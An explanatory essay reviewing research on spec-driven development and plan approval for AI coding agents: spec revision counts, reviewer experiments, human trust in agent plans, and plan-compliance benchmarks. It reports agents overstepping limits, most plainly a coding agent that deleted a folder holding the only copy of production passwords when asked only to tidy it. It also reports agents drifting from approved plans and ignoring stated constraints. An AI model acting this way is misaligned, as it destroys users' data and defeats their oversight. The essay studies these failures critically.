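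The split is rough. Abenhaïm's total combines defects with ambiguities and "architectural deviations", and the same model found, judged and fixed them all, with no independent check that each was real. The counts also didn't fall steadily. The fourth check of the code led to 21 corrections, the fifth to two and the eighth to 13. Some of the later corrections may have repaired damage done by earlier ones. The agent still made ten corrections in the 15th check, then none in the 16th and 17th. Finding nothing twice is some evidence that little was left to find, but it could also mean that the agent was unable to notice any errors that remained.

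The program behaved as specified on its first run, and Abenhaïm observed no bug in about thirty further sessions. The project's existing unit tests showed no regression. The change took three days and cost $2,430 in model use. Abenhaïm acknowledges that his company makes and distributes the agent, that he did the work and reported it himself, and that he had no comparison with another method. Thirty sessions is also few for a change like this one, in which a fault may appear only when the user closes a panel at a particular moment. The case is good evidence that an agent can complete a very large change this way and that a heavily revised spec still leaves many errors to be found later, but it is little evidence of how often the method works.

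*Trust the Spec, Not the Code* also skipped line-by-line code review but relied more on observed behaviour. The program checked a conservation rule for the bank's accounts at each stage of a simulation, and the rule held in every run. The simulation's output suggested that the implementation was correct on the first attempt. A check like that will catch a transfer that loses money, but not a transfer to the wrong customer, because the total stays the same.

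### Reviewing code with and without a spec

In a small experiment in InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* (2026), reviewers did not find more errors in finished code when they had the spec, which is meant to record what the developer wanted. Five reviewers, each with three to ten years of experience, examined two banking services written by AI. Each reviewed one service with the approved spec and design, and the other with only a description of its public functions. They couldn't run the code. The services contained 11 and 10 known departures from the spec.

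Reviewers found 52.5% of the departures from the spec when they had it and 51.8% when they didn't. Their reviews took about 48 minutes with the spec and 27 without. With the spec, they tied 81% of their findings to a specific requirement. Without it, they had no requirements to cite, and they kept noting that they couldn't tell whether a behaviour was intended. Ninety reviews by three AI models showed the same pattern, with 37.6% of departures found with the spec and 37.7% without.

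The experiment had five reviewers, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The choice of domain may also matter. Any experienced programmer expects a bank transfer to happen once and leave the total unchanged, so many of the faults probably looked wrong even without a document. But common sense doesn't settle when the session clock should start. Some applications legitimately start it at login, so a reviewer who hasn't seen the developer's choice has no reason to object.

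The experiment also shows a limit of automated tests. A single test suite missed real defects that the reviewers had found, so the experiment's author had to inspect the source code to establish the list of departures.

### Do better specs go with fewer defects?

Claudino and colleagues also tested whether repositories with better specs have better code. They scored each repository from 0 to 30 on qualities such as completeness and consistency, then compared the scores with measurements of the code taken in September 2026. The table gives medians for the lowest, middle and highest-scoring groups, each roughly a third of the sample.

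| Measure | Lowest | Middle | Highest | Cliff's delta, highest against lowest | Rank correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs per 1,000 lines | 0.248 | 0.278 | 0.235 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines | 0.178 | 0.274 | 0.092 | −0.29 | −0.13 |
| Complexity per 1,000 lines | 162.3 | 161.7 | 137.2 | −0.42 | −0.21 |
| Share of commits that fix bugs | 20.4% | 20.0% | 11.8% | −0.33 | −0.21 |

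Cliff's delta measures how much two groups overlap, from 0 for no difference to 1 or −1 for complete separation. A delta of −0.17 means if you picked one repository at random from each group, the one with the better specs would have fewer bugs per line about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It would have a smaller share of bug-fixing commits about 67% of the time.

The link with bugs is the weakest part of the result. The highest and lowest groups did not differ significantly in bug density (p = 0.10), and the middle group had the most bugs. Across the whole range of scores, the correlation was significant (p = 0.035), but it accounts for only about 3% of the variation in rank. The test was also one-sided, so it could only detect fewer bugs with better specs. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07.

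The bug count is also limited because the researchers used SonarQube, a program that scans code for suspicious patterns without running it. SonarQube might flag a variable that the code uses before setting, but it can't check whether the session clock starts when the developer wanted it to. It therefore can't detect most of the errors that a spec is best suited to prevent.

The share of bug-fixing commits is closer to what matters, and it shows a larger difference. But repositories in the highest group had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with 3 in the lowest. Bigger teams may write fuller specs and also test more, review each other's work and have more experienced members. The extra testing, review or experience could reduce fixes even if nobody read the specs. The researchers also identified fixes by the start of the commit message, such as "fix:", so the figure partly reflects how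 a team labels its work. They did not control for project size, age or language, and they describe the results as a source of hypotheses.

Such a link can easily mislead. When He and colleagues adjusted for developers being busier after merging AI-labelled code, the excess of bug fixes was only 0.3 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. The EPIC comparison has no equivalent check.

In a larger study, Hill (2026) examines 88,052 pull requests from 119 open-source repositories to test whether spec-driven development reduces defects. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Hill identifies spec-driven work by signs such as a linked issue, a reference to a design document or structured requirements in the pull request's description. An issue is an entry in a project's list of bugs and requests, and it may be a single sentence. The study therefore compares documented changes with undocumented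 ones and does not test whether an agent makes fewer errors when it works from a spec. Selection is a problem here too, and it could bias the result in either direction. Careful developers may link their changes to issues more often, which would make specs look more effective than they are, but developers may also document difficult changes more thoroughly, which would make specs look less effective.

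Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides which tasks get a spec. An InfoQ article reports several, using a mix of 2026 models. On ten kinds of short programming task, two strong models passed 59% of the time when they went straight to the code and 92% when they wrote a spec first. But they passed 95% of the time when they reasoned about unusual cases first and wrote no spec. Almost all of the spec's apparent benefit came from making the model reason before coding.

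On the harder banking service, a weak model seemed to benefit from a spec only when it wrote the spec first and then coded from it in a separate step. It passed 45% of the checks that way, compared with 23.8% when it wrote both in one response or wrote only the code. That gain rests on four runs and could be chance (p ≈ 0.18), and the separate step also gave the model a second pass at the problem. A strong model gained only about two points from the spec because it already handled the task well. These results suggest that specs help most when a task is near the limit of what the model can do, though that limit has since moved.

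### Does an error cost more the later someone finds it?

The traditional argument for checking plans is that errors cost more to fix when they are found late. Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, made this argument famous in the 1970s and 1980s. He argued that an error in the requirements is cheap to fix while it is still on paper, but that later the team must also redo the design, code and tests that depend on it. On large projects, he said, fixing it after delivery could cost 100 times as much.

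In 2016, Menzies and colleagues studied 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no consistent or substantial increase in the effort to resolve an issue when the team left it until a later phase. The factor of 100 therefore can't be treated as a general law. The finding doesn't refute Boehm's figures for the projects he described, since methods and tools had changed a great deal by the time of the study. The projects studied also followed a disciplined process with frequent reviews, which may keep errors from spreading far.

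People who advocate specs for agents still argue that errors are easier to fix when found early. Abenhaïm writes that fixing a defect in the spec means changing a paragraph, while fixing the same defect in the code takes a set of connected changes. He doesn't measure this, but his reported times allow a rough comparison. The 14 sessions on the spec averaged 35 minutes, or about 6 minutes of agent time per correction. The 17 checks of the code took 7 to 45 minutes each, plus 15 to 60 minutes for making corrections, or between 3 and 14 minutes per correction. The spec figure falls within the range for code, so there is no sign that errors found late take much longer to fix. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of errors were different, and one correction to the spec may have prevented a dozen in the code.

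Agents change the argument by making one part of fixing a late error much faster. The full job involves noticing the error, working out what the software should have done, changing the code, checking the new version and dealing with whatever happened in the meantime. An agent can change the code in minutes, and it can often help to locate the fault. If the developer sees in the diff that the clock starts at login, a single sentence to the agent will correct it, and finding the error late has added almost no work. Finding it in the diff might even have been quicker than thinking through the plan, because some people find it easier to recognise a wrong behaviour than to foresee it.

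Quick recoding doesn't help much if the error reaches customers. The company can change the renewal rule in an afternoon, but users have already lost their forms, and somebody had to connect their complaints to a rule about sessions. By then, other work may also depend on the mistake, such as a help page that tells users to save every 20 minutes. Each new version also needs another review, and people haven't become faster at reading as coding has sped up. Finding an error late still does harm when the error is hard to notice, when it damages something outside the code, or when other people have started to rely on it. Otherwise, building the wrong thing and then correcting it can be a sensible way to find out what the plan should have contained.

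### One misunderstanding in the spec, the code and the tests

Agarwal and colleagues point out that when one agent writes the spec, the program and the tests, a single misunderstanding can pass into all three. The three are therefore not separate pieces of evidence, and they can agree even when the work is wrong.

Suppose the agent takes "add a 30-minute session expiry" to mean 30 minutes from login. It writes in the spec that a session lasts 30 minutes, then writes code that starts the clock at login and never resets it. In one test, it logs in and sends a request after 29 minutes, which succeeds. In another, it logs in and sends a request after 31 minutes, which leads to the login page. Both tests pass, and an automated comparison of the code with the spec finds no mismatch.

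The four-step plan called for these two tests, but they give the same results under both designs. If the user does nothing between login and the test request, 30 minutes from login and 30 minutes from the last action end at the same moment. A test that separates the designs needs a request in between. Suppose the user logs in, clicks something after 20 minutes and clicks again 40 minutes after login. The second click works if the clock restarts with each request, but fails if the clock runs from login. An agent that never thought of restarting the clock has no reason to write this test, and a developer who sees tests pass at 29 and 31 minutes might reasonably think the timeout works as intended.

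A fresh session or a second model doesn't necessarily help, because both would compare the code with the same document. "A session lasts 30 minutes" fits either design, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that an agent may judge code consistent with an ambiguous requirement for this reason. Abenhaïm's protocol has the same gap. His agent compared the spec with the old code and then the new code with the spec, which could reveal false assumptions and faulty implementation, but not that the agent had misunderstood what he wanted. He guarded against that by making a long, detailed request, discussing scope at the start and using the program himself at the end.

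Some practitioners interviewed by Agarwal and colleagues insist that an agent must not review its own implementation. A separate reviewer can catch something the first agent overlooked, but it can't supply information that neither of them has. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that a person write or approve the acceptance criteria even if agents produce everything else, because the developer's intention can be stated there independently of the agents. Approving the criteria requires knowing what the tests check. One developer told Claudino and colleagues that agents report "780 tests have passed" while he knows nothing about what those tests cover. For the session task, the useful question is what should happen to a user who clicks after 20 minutes and again after 40, which only the developer or the company can answer.

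## How well do people judge a plan before approving it?

Only about a third of the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed read specs in full, so people may miss an error because they didn't read that part of the spec. Researchers therefore have to show people a plan and ask them to judge it to find out how well they do so. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) did this with 248 people recruited online, who used an agent for six everyday tasks such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights.

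### Six tasks, four ways of working

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that newer ones surpassed long ago. For each task, it presented a numbered plan and then carried it out in a simulation, taking one action per main step. About half of the participants could edit the plan by rewording, adding, deleting or splitting steps, while the rest had to use it as written. Independently of this, about half could intervene during execution by giving feedback on an action or choosing a different one, while for the rest the agent ran automatically. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people.

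The experiment had three main measures:

- **Plan quality** is the researchers' score from 1 to 5. A plan scores 5 if it covers every requirement with all the necessary details. A score of 3 or 4 means that it covers the requirements but implies a wrong action or gets a detail wrong. A 2 means that it breaks the format the agent needs, and a 1 that it leaves a requirement out.
- **Calibrated trust** compares that score with the participant's answer to a yes-or-no question, whether executing the plan could provide a correct outcome. It is 1 if the participant trusted a plan that scored 5 or distrusted one that scored less, and 0 otherwise.
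- **Execution accuracy** is the share of runs that ended in the correct result. Harmless extra actions, such as an additional flight search, don't count against it.

The trust column in the table covers the two groups that could not edit the plan. The last four columns give execution accuracy, broken down by what participants could change.

| Task | Score of the initial plan | Trusted the plan | Nothing | Execution only | Plan only | Both |
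|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two currency trades | 2 | 80–89% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| 2. Credit card payment | 3 | 79–89% | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| 3. Television repair | 3 | 90–97% | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| 4. Weekday alarm | 5 | 94–97% | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| 5. Return flight | 5 | 84–87% | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| 6. Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 87% | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

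### Trust was the same for good plans and bad ones

When participants couldn't edit a flawed plan, 79% to 97% of them trusted it. Averaged over the two groups, they trusted the three correct plans no more often than the three flawed ones, 87% of the time in each case. Across all four groups, whether people trusted a plan was almost unrelated to its quality (the correlation was 0.06).

The average score for calibrated trust was about 0.50 in every group, the same score a person would get by trusting every plan, since half of the tasks started with a correct one. He, Demartini and Gadiraju also report a strong correlation (0.72) between plan quality and calibrated trust, which they interpret as people calibrating better when the plan is good. But the correlation arises mostly because people who approve nearly every plan are scored as well calibrated whenever the plan is correct.

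The measure is also weak because it compares trust with the plan's score, although the question was about the outcome. The flawed plan for the credit card payment still led to the right result in 78% of fully automatic runs, so trusting it was reasonable. The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, so the 81% of participants who trusted it count as calibrated, but only 6% of the automatic runs ended well. Task 1 is the clearest case of misplaced trust, because at least 80% of participants in each of the two groups trusted a plan that never worked.

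### What editing changed

In Task 1, the agent had to make two currency trades, and the plan put both in one step. Because the agent carried out only one action per step, it made one trade and skipped the other. Participants had learned this rule in a tutorial and had a button for splitting steps, but only 10% to 13% of those who could edit the plan ended up with both trades. People who could intervene only during execution never succeeded, because they couldn't add a step at that point.

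The plan for the alarm in task 4 was already correct, and letting people edit it lowered accuracy from 95% to 75% when execution was automatic. Without the runs in which an edit had lowered the plan's quality, accuracy in the group that could edit was 94%, so nearly all of the loss came from people who had made a good plan worse. Editing also lowered the average quality of the other two correct plans, but without a clear effect on the results.

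On task 6, the plan needed no fixing. The agent usually went wrong later, when it chose a suggested itinerary that didn't match the request. Accuracy rose from 6% to 23% when people were involved in execution, but was only 3% when they just edited the plan. Checking actions was hardly a reliable safeguard either, since more than three quarters of the people who could have corrected the choice still ended up with the wrong trip.

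Across all six tasks, neither kind of involvement consistently affected accuracy, partly because a good plan didn't guarantee a good result. Of the 717 runs whose plan scored 5, about a third failed, mostly because the agent filled in a wrong detail or couldn't produce a valid action.

Participants who could edit the plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration on a standard workload questionnaire than those who couldn't. They were also less confident in the plans, but not selectively enough for this to be useful. Their calibrated trust was no better than that of people who couldn't edit, and on task 4 it was worse. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, though one participant who found the planning hard wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

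### What this experiment can't settle

The accuracy figures are for GPT-3.5-turbo. A current agent would be much less likely to skip the second trade or book the wrong itinerary. The flaw in task 1 also depended on a formatting rule that most products don't have, and a person given the same step would have made both trades. The finding about trust depends less on the model, since it concerns how people read a tidy list of steps. Misplaced trust could increase with better models, because people who see fewer bad plans have less reason to look for them, but the study didn't test this.

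The participants were also a poor match for someone delegating their own work. They had just learned the interface, they hadn't written the requests, and the money and the trip at stake weren't theirs. They earned about £8 an hour, plus five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result. Claude Code users, who reject 39% of plans by Anthropic's count, may be more demanding about their own projects.

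Each task also had only one plan, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a flaw from the other effects of the task. The three tasks with flawed plans were the three that people in a pilot had rated as riskier, which, if anything, should have made participants more suspicious of those plans.

### Professionals and stronger models

In a newer study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Khadpe and colleagues (2026) had professionals look for planted faults. The participants were five data scientists, five designers, five product managers and five software engineers at a large technology company. Without any AI help, they first had to improve a plan for analysing which employees use Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and then criticise a finished analysis. Both documents contained the same five faults, and the finished analysis had three more.

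| Planted fault | Caught in the plan (of 20) | Caught in the result (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Drops employees who never used Copilot, so nobody can calculate an adoption rate | 12 | 5 |
| Compares departments but not levels of seniority | 10 | 9 |
| Measures adoption only by days of use | 9 | 8 |
| Treats a correlation above 0.3 as a conclusion | 4 | 2 |
| Presents correlations to managers as a bar chart | 4 | 4 |
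| Chart scale makes near-zero correlations look different | – | 3 |
| Code does not do what the text next to it claims | – | 0 |
| Write-up never states that there was no relationship | – | 0 |

Participants caught the five shared faults 39 times out of a possible 100 in the plan and 28 out of 100 in the result. This gives some support for reviewing plans, since the same people reviewed both. But one fault accounts for most of the difference, and people who had already corrected something in the plan may not have mentioned it again. They also edited the plan directly but responded to the result by writing the agent's next prompt, which may have encouraged them to be brief.

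Even in the plan, professionals who had been told to improve it missed 61% of the faults. A developer about to click "approve" has no such instruction. A reader could find the faults that everyone missed in the result only by checking a statement against the code or the numbers.

Ma and colleagues also gave the participants 30 minutes with an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data did not record who had left, so someone had to invent a substitute for that information. Without guidance, the agent tended to calculate the substitute from the same columns it then used to predict it, which makes the model's accuracy high but meaningless. Fifteen participants got as far as training a model. Eleven of those models had this flaw, and none of the eleven participants noticed it, including four whom the study classed as experts. People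 who had reported more trust in AI beforehand tended to be more confident in their output afterwards (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no more valid or complete. This matches the earlier experiment, even though this study used a far better AI model and more skilled users.

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 people at an industry research lab who used language models daily or constantly but rated their trust in them below the middle of the scale. Each participant repaired plans for eight questions, such as the distance between two athletes' birthplaces, using a planner that ran on GPT-4o. Ten of the 13 preferred to inspect and clean up the plan before running anything. They checked carefully at first, but as they tired they began to accept intermediate results that merely looked plausible. More advanced editing tools made the work feel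 easier, but the plans were slightly better with the basic tools.

A planner may also fail to fix a fault that the reviewer has spotted. In a separate test on 50 school mathematics problems, He, Kim and colleagues damaged correct plans and gave the planner an instruction that described the exact fix. When the planner rewrote the whole plan, the final answer was right 84% of the time. When it saw and rewrote only the part that needed changing, the answer was right 55% of the time, and only 13% of the time if the fix was to add a missing step. These results are for GPT-4o and current models should do better, but a reviewer who asks for a correction still has to read the new plan.

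Another problem in the 2025 experiment was that nobody could go back to the plan once execution had begun. Some joint planning systems allow this. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a Microsoft system for web and coding tasks, the user can edit the plan, ask for a new one or accept it. If the agent finds during the run that it needs a new plan, it writes one and asks the user to approve it. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) lets scientific researchers alternate between planning and execution with an agent inside a shared document. Either arrangement would have helped someone who saw the first currency trade go through and wondered about the second, but not the many who thought the plan was fine. The benchmark scores for Magentic-UI don't show how much joint planning improves results, because those runs didn't involve the user.

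The user studies therefore all found that people, including professionals, accept many flawed plans and results. They don't show whether experts also make good plans worse by editing them, as the online participants did with the alarm. Testing that would require a comparison group that couldn't edit the plan, and neither of the newer studies had one.

### Why a plausible plan misleads

All the initial plans in the 2025 experiment had a clear structure and covered most of the requirements, and He, Demartini and Gadiraju suggest that this is why people trusted them. A language model produces numbered steps and confident wording whether or not the content is right. When a colleague writes a well-organised plan that covers every point of the request, the organisation is evidence of care because producing it took thought.

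In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey-based study of 192 users in German-speaking countries, participants described judging an LLM's answers by plausibility and, where checking wasn't feasible or little was at stake, by intuition. They often verified answers that mattered to them professionally or personally, but usually accepted answers to everyday questions without checking. Accepting a recipe this way is sensible, but the same habit works badly for an agent's plan because a step that looks ordinary may move money.

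The wording of a faulty plan is often fine. The step with two currency trades accurately described what the user wanted, but it failed because of how the agent turned steps into actions. In the session task, "Set the session lifetime to 30 minutes" also sounds reasonable, unless the developer thinks of a user whose session could expire halfway through a form. Plausible wording makes people less likely to think of such cases.

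An AI's draft can also distract readers from their own ideas. One data scientist in the study by Ma and colleagues said that people who start with the AI keep relying on it, and that he had become more involved with its output than with his original idea. He understood his analysis better than almost all the other participants understood theirs, so this isn't only a problem for beginners.

### Does correcting a plan help people state what they want?

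Defenders of plan review make a good argument that, even if people are bad at finding faults, writing or correcting a plan makes them work out what they want and tell the agent. Agarwal and colleagues suggested something similar about specs. A developer might overlook a missing step in the plan for the session task but still benefit if reading "30 minutes" makes them realize that the clock should restart with every click.

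The 2025 experiment can't refute this, because participants received each request in writing and the researchers had already decided what counted as correct. The same was true of the study that used questions about athletes' birthplaces. Participants in both studies could only make corrections to match what someone else wanted, so any benefit from working out their own intentions would not have shown up.

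The text messages people sent the planner in the second of these studies are weak evidence against the reply. Of the 178 messages, 169 prescribed a specific change, such as splitting a step, and only nine described what was wrong and left the solution to the planner. Editing a plan seems to lead people to discuss its steps, and they can rearrange steps for a long time without mentioning the goal. The evidence is weak because the questions were fixed, which gave people little reason to discuss goals.

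The attrition task comes closer to a test, because participants had to decide what counted as a sign that someone was about to leave. Five of them began by exploring the data and breaking the problem down, and their work scored 65% for validity. The work of the nine who pasted the task description into the agent scored 51%. But participants chose their own approach, and four of the five explorers were experts, compared with three of the nine, so expertise could explain the gap. The explorers also completed only 18% of the required output, while the nine completed 82%.

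The same task shows that the reply is likely to fail when people don't know enough about the subject. One product manager gave the agent only basic information, and said he would have given it much more if he had had an opinion based on prior learning. A designer spent the whole session asking good questions and ended with almost nothing built. Planning can help people express a preference they already have or can form quickly, but it can't give them the knowledge they need to choose a sound measure of attrition.

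An experiment could separate the effect of stating the goal from the effect of judging the plan by giving participants a need without giving them the words for it. For example, they could use an application that logs them out in the middle of a form, and then ask an agent to fix the session expiry. The researchers would know what a good result looks like, but the participants would have to put it into words themselves. They would be assigned at random to one of four groups:

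- The first group sends a short request and gets the result.
- The second also writes down what the finished application must do. The agent receives this, but the participant never sees a plan.
- The third reads the plan and can approve it or ask for another, without explaining why.
- The fourth writes the statement and then reviews the plan.

In half of the cases, the researchers would plant a fault in the plan that is unrelated to the lost form, such as leaving out the step that sends users to the login page. If stating the goal helps, the second and fourth groups should lose fewer forms, even among people in the fourth who miss the planted fault. If judging the plan helps, the third and fourth groups should have fewer planted faults in the finished application. A fifth group could write the statement and review the plan, but the researchers would withhold the statement from the agent.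 This would show whether writing the statement makes people better reviewers or only gives the agent more information.

Participants should also have several tasks running at once, because people who delegate to agents seldom give one plan their full attention. The twelve technology workers in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) had several tasks running when they used Magentic-UI. If the second group did about as well as the fourth, a few well-chosen questions before the work starts could replace much of the effort people now put into approving plans.

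## Do agents carry out the plan that was approved?

Agents often depart from plans, though the available measurements don't cover plans that a person has approved for the task. In most products, an approved plan is text that the model reads as it works. Nothing forces its next action to match the next step, so the agent can drift from the plan, as practitioners described. Researchers have measured similar situations, in which the agent gets a standard plan, writes its own or must follow limits stated in the request.

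### Scoring a run against its plan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, as it tried to fix real bugs reported on GitHub. Its standard instructions contain a plan with four phases:

1. **Navigation:** find and read the relevant code.
2. **Reproduction:** write a test that fails because of the bug.
3. **Patch:** edit the application's code.
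4. **Validation:** run that test and new ones on the patched code.

The researchers' program assigned each action in a run to a phase. Two of the researchers also labelled 320 actions by hand, and their labels matched the program's almost perfectly. The program then calculated three measures, each with a maximum of 1:

- **Phase compliance** is the share of the plan's phases that occur at least once.
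- **Order compliance** looks at when each phase first occurs. It is the largest number of phases that started in the planned order, divided by the number of phases in the plan. Returning to an earlier phase doesn't lower it.
- **Phase fidelity** is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run combined. It drops when the agent does a kind of work that the plan doesn't include.

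The overall score is the geometric mean of the three, which is the cube root of their product.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent spent four steps on a reproduction test before it looked at the code. It went through all four planned phases and added none, so phase compliance and fidelity are both 1. Three of the four phases started in the planned order, so order compliance is 0.75. The overall score is (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.91.

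In another example, the agent read some code, patched it and submitted the patch without testing it. Phase compliance is 0.5. Order compliance is also 0.5, because a missing phase counts against the order too. Fidelity is 1, so the overall score is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

Neither run fixed its bug, so a score of 0.91 doesn't guarantee good work. The score can also fall when the agent does something useful. If the agent completes all four phases in order and also runs the project's existing tests, fidelity drops to 4/5 and the overall score to about 0.93. Liu and colleagues consider those extra tests good practice, but running them lowers the score almost as much as starting in the wrong order.

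### What happens when the plan changes

The study covers 21,120 runs with four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. Newer models have overtaken all of them. Most of the runs were on 497 problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Besides the standard plan, the researchers tried:

- no plan;
- the plan without reproduction;
- the plan without validation;
- the plan with the project's existing tests added at the start and end;
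- the plan with a closing summary added;
- the plan with the patch before reproduction;
- the standard plan, repeated every five steps.

The table gives average scores for the setting with reminders. Each cell has the score for runs that solved the problem, then the score for runs that didn't. Overall scores were similar without reminders, except for DeepSeek-V3, which complied less.

| Model | Phase compliance | Order compliance | Phase fidelity | Overall |
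|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.92 / 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 / 0.80 | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.85 / 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.75 / 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.61 / 0.28 | 0.59 / 0.28 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.71 / 0.42 |

Devstral-small carried out nearly every phase of the plan in order but added work that the plan didn't include. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing but skipped phases or changed their order. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction phase on easy problems and followed the plan more closely on hard ones.

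Under the standard plan, three of the four models complied more on problems they solved than on problems they failed, but the difference was statistically significant only for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 mini complied less on problems it solved, though not significantly. This is weak evidence that following the plan causes success, because a run that breaks down early fails and also misses the later phases, which lowers its measured compliance. Problem difficulty also affects both compliance and success.

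The comparisons between plans are stronger evidence, because the researchers chose what the agent was told. Every model solved fewer problems without the plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which largely worked through the usual phases anyway, and large for DeepSeek-R1.

Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini solved fewer problems with a plan that left out only the reproduction-test phase than with no plan at all. They also wrote reproduction tests less consistently, and the omission seems to have worked as an instruction to skip them. This is worrying for someone who approves plans, because an agent might skip a necessary step it would otherwise have taken out of habit if the approved plan doesn't mention it.

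Adding even sensible steps to the plan could also hurt performance. Running the existing tests first made DeepSeek-V3 noticeably worse, probably because the long test output distracted it from the bug. This step made little difference to Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which already ran those tests. Adding a closing summary barely affected any model except DeepSeek-R1, which then sent malformed tool requests on 413 problems. It did the same on 349 problems when the plan left out reproducing the bug, so its results overstate how much changing the plan affects a model that can use its tools reliably.

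Reminders every five steps increased the number of solved problems for all four models, but clearly raised the compliance score only for DeepSeek-V3. According to Liu and colleagues, the reminders kept agents from exploring irrelevant parts of the project. The compliance score doesn't measure that improvement, because reading the wrong folder still counts as navigation.

On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that the models are less likely to have seen in training, compliance was 13% lower on average. That figure comes from just 31 problems, chosen because at least one model had solved them with the standard plan.

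All of these plans were generic. "Reproduce the bug" applies to almost any repair, and the sequence of phases probably appeared many times in the models' training data. But a plan for the session task has specific steps, such as renewing the session on every request, and the agent could skip that step and still complete all four phases.

### Plans that agents write themselves

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested task-specific plans. Three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) wrote a plan for each task, then worked through the task one action at a time with the plan in view. A program counted a plan as followed only if the agent carried out every checkable step in order, though the agent could take other actions in between.

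On simulated household tasks, one set of website tasks and SWE-bench Verified, agents kept the plan in 12% to 45% of runs. The paper's text gives the lower end as about 22%, but its results table has Gemma-4-26B at 12.1% on SWE-bench Verified. On WebArena, another set of website tasks, the range was 42% to 68%. Longer plans generally fared worse, as the ranges across the three models show:

| Steps in the plan | Household tasks | Website tasks (Mind2Web) | Bug fixes (SWE-bench Verified) |
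|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 37–50% | 25–39% | 13–26% |
| 6–7 | 5–21% | 13–31% | 4–16% |
| 8–10 | 0–1% | 9–13% | 6–21% |

The decline is partly due to longer plans having more steps to miss, since one missed step fails the whole plan. An agent that carries out each step 80% of the time would carry out a full plan of four or five steps in about 37% of runs, and one of six or seven in about 23%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rates on the household tasks were similar, at 37% and 21%. The other two models' rates fell faster, so they probably had more trouble with each step as plans got longer.

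Even people find it hard to judge whether an agent followed its plan. Two annotators who checked 100 of the household runs agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the program agreed with them about as well. The exact percentages are therefore somewhat uncertain, but the results on programming tasks give little reason to think that agents follow unenforced plans well.

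Giving the model a plan to read also made little difference. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 38% of problems without a plan and 36% with one. It solved 44% when the harness broke the task into subgoals and assigned them to the model. Enforcing the plan raised its success on household tasks from 48% to 92%, but the best method tried several plans and picked the most promising result, so extra attempts explain part of the gain.

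Enforcing the order of the steps didn't guarantee that the agent finished the plan. When the household agents couldn't revise their plan, they completed all of its steps in 54% to 73% of tasks before they ran out of allowed actions. Agents that could revise the remaining steps as they went completed every step, but an agent that can rewrite its plan may end up following a version nobody approved.

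### Limits stated in the request

A plan often includes constraints as well as steps, such as "do not touch the login page" or "run the tests before reporting that the work is done". *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents follow such constraints across 358 programming tasks, each with about eight of them. The constraints cover which files the agent may change, what it must report, the order of work, tests and tools.

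The best of 19 combinations of model and harness was Claude Opus 4.8 running in Cline, an open-source harness. It met 70.1% of individual constraints but passed every scored item on only 19.0% of tasks. If failures had been independent and spread evenly across tasks, it would have passed every item on about 3% of them, so the failures must have been concentrated in some tasks. Opus 4.8 is the strongest model in any of these studies, though newer models have since overtaken it.

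The strict figure makes agents look somewhat worse than they are. A forgotten line in the final report counts as much as a broken interface, and so does a minor constraint that the agent correctly gave up to meet a more important one. Five engineers who reviewed a sample of the constraints judged that about 6% couldn't be met. If such constraints were spread evenly across tasks, more than a third of tasks would contain at least one, and no agent could get a perfect score on those tasks.

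Still, 70.1% for single constraints is not high when the request states each one explicitly. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 43.6% of the tasks, so at least 24.6% of all tasks ended with working code but at least one failed item. A developer who only ran the tests would have accepted that work.

Agents had particular trouble doing things in the required order. For three models in two harnesses, they met 46.7% of the requirements to do one thing before another, compared with 58.1% of those that only had to be met together. The true figure for ordering may be lower, because the model that graded these runs sometimes accepted the right actions in the wrong order. Across a wider set of seven models, agents did worst on reporting, where they met 41.0% of constraints. They met 66.6% of the limits on what they could change, presumably because it is easier to avoid a forbidden file than to remember to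 report something at the end.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents' actions that go beyond a harmless request. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files and an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of the production passwords. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything in the folder.

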